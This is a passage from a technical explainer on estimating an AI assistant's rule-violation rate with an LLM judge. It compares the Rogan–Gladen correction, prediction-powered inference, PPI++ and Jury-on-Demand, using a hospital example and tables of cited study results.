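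It's better to search in a way that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. The hospital could collect every conversation where a patient mentions chest pain, a swollen calf or another urgent symptom, since violations should be much more common there. It could also delete the same-day advice from compliant answers to create violations, though doctors would need to check that each edited answer breaks the rule. Deletion produces subtler violations than asking someone to write a bad answer, but they may still be easier or harder for the judge to catch than the assistant's own mistakes.

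### Correcting the violation rate

The developer may also want to know how often the assistant breaks the rule. The earlier conversion of a 9.25% flag rate into a 5% violation rate used the Rogan–Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version that is easier to interpret. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate.

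The correction is tempting because the developer could take the judge's error rates from another clause or system and skip the labelling. In the earlier example, assuming a specificity of 0.95 when it was really 0.90 turned a true violation rate of 5% into an estimate of 10.6%. When only the specificity is wrong, the error in the corrected rate is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(\text{assumed specificity} - \text{true specificity})}{J}$$

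where $\pi$ is the true violation rate and $J$ is Youden's J, calculated from the error rates the developer assumed. Here $J$ is 0.85, and the 5-point mistake becomes an error of 5.6 points. If $J$ were 0.3, the same mistake would produce an error of almost 16 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend reusing a judge's error rates when prevalence has changed, on the assumption that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same if the judge and its prompt do. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where that assumption fails. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

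The table shows how much more accurate Gemma was than Qwen, in percentage points, according to each method.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |

With shared error rates, the correction made the estimate worse in both subjects. The 95% interval for biology ran from −49.3 to −19.4, entirely on the side of the wrong model. With each model's own error rates, the biology interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which no longer pointed to the wrong model but was too wide to show which model was better.

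Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ for each model and checking whether the values differ. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. Using error rates from another clause is probably even riskier, because Fiedler changed only the model that wrote the answers, while a new clause changes the correct verdicts.

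The correction can fail even with local labels if there are too few of them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on film recommendations from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because it turns a flag rate of zero into an estimate of zero or less, whatever error rates are used. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects.

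*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the method more carefully. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the researchers accounted for the uncertainty in both figures when calculating their intervals. They still had to assume that these rates held across all 65,704 pairs the classifier judged.

The best mix of labels depends on what the developer wants to estimate. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the assistant breaks the rule 5% of the time. With labels on 100 violations and 100 compliant answers, the corrected violation rate has a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 9.8%, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most answers are compliant. A rule from Lee and colleagues would split the 200 labels into about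 175 compliant answers and 25 violations, which narrows the interval to between 1.3% and 8.7%. With fewer labeled violations, though, the developer gets a less precise estimate of how many violations the judge misses.

Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 points in one of their examples. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, so their formula cuts off the half of the interval that would be negative. If the same judge had accepted 70% of answers instead of 30%, the formula would give an interval about 17 points wide with 200 labels.

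### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades every answer, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the sample to estimate how far the judge's flag rate is from the true rate. This method doesn't require estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

For example, suppose the judge flags 9.25% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, doctors find violations in 5.5%, while the judge flags 10%. The judge's flag rate is 4.5 points too high on the sample, so the developer subtracts 4.5 from 9.25 and estimates a violation rate of 4.75%.

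A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

$$\hat\pi = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the estimated violation rate, $\bar Y$ is the violation rate that people found in the sample, and the two $p$ terms are the judge's flag rates on all answers and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. According to Fiedler, the estimate is most precise when $\lambda$ is roughly $\pi(1-\pi)J/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the judge's flag rate. If the judge is no better than guessing, $J$ is 0, so $\lambda$ is also 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

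The table compares the methods for the same judge, assuming a true violation rate of 5%, 200 random labels and a very large number of judged answers. The margins are approximate.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.6 points |

The original method does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false alarms add noise. PPI++ does as well as about 340 human labels would on their own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

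It isn't unusual for human labels alone to beat the Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough for the correction to do better than the same number of human labels used alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels on a representative sample of answers from the system being measured. Suppose the developer instead used a set that was half violations. The judge would flag 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points below the true 50%, so the original method would add 2.5 points to the judge's raw rate of 9.25% and estimate a violation rate of 11.75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it uses the labels only to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

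According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method assume that researchers choose what to label without regard to earlier results, though newer versions relax this assumption. The hospital would therefore do best to keep two sets of labelled answers, a random sample for estimating the violation rate and a set rich in violations for measuring sensitivity.

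PPI++ can also fail when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference of 4.8. It also estimates only an average, so the hospital can't use it to identify which of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

### Predicting reliability without new labels

Some researchers try to predict where a judge will fail from earlier mistakes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called Jury-on-Demand, which picks different judges for each item:

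1. Ten judges score responses that people have already scored.
2. For each judge, a small model learns to predict from features of the text, such as its length and topic, whether the judge's score will be close to the human one.
3. On a new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to those it expects to be more reliable.

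Li and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar material by leaving out one data source at a time during training. The first three sources in the table test whether an answer is relevant, and the other four test whether a summary is faithful to its source. The figures are Kendall's $\tau$ between the system's scores and people's scores.

| Source left out | Jury-on-Demand | Fixed jury | Best single judge |
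|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MS MARCO | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| DialSummEval | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| SummEval | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| UniSumEval | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Jury-on-Demand did best on six of the seven sources, though usually by a small margin. The comparison with the best single judge is demanding, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which judge that was. GPT-OSS-120B was a strong choice throughout, and Jury-on-Demand beat it by an average of 0.02.

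These results don't show that the system would work on a new clause, because the judges answered the same question even when the sources changed. Li and colleagues train a separate predictor for each combination of judge, task and quality being scored, so a new clause would require new human scores. The predictors are also only moderately good. In the two tasks for which Li and colleagues report details, the predictors rated a reliable score above an unreliable one in 61% to 78% of random pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. The hospital also can't get an error rate from a higher correlation with people's scores.

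Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tried only to rank domains by how accurate a classifier would be on them. They trained classifiers on one domain, used a second model to predict which items in the other domains the classifiers would get wrong, and ranked the domains by the predicted number of errors. They tested this method on offensive and inoffensive tweets from 15 American cities and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories.

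| Model predicting the errors | Average rank correlation, tweets | Average rank correlation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the weaker results on reviews to the classifiers' similar accuracy across product categories. The standard deviation was 1.5 points across categories, compared with 2.8 across cities, so small errors in the estimates could change how the categories ranked. When they artificially widened the differences, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

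That explanation doesn't account for the large difference between Gemma and Llama on the same reviews. Someone who had chosen Gemma for its results on tweets would have got a useless ranking of product categories. The study also tested classifiers rather than judges, and the labelling rule stayed the same within each dataset. Still, a developer with dozens of new clauses could use this kind of rough ranking to decide which ones to label first, because a mistake in the order would do little harm.

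Other methods look for signs of unreliability in the judges' own verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) shows each pair of responses to several judges under altered conditions, then separates the preference that the judges share from each judge's bias and the effect of the alteration. A verdict is suspect if it differs from the one predicted from the other judges' verdicts. But if every judge passes an answer because they all miss that a swollen calf can be urgent, the method has no disagreement to detect.

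Deleting the clause from the prompt is another test that needs no labels. It can show whether the judge uses the clause, but not whether the judge applies it correctly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) lists trusted labels as the requirement for finding where a judge errs and in which direction. It recommends reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately for each checklist line.
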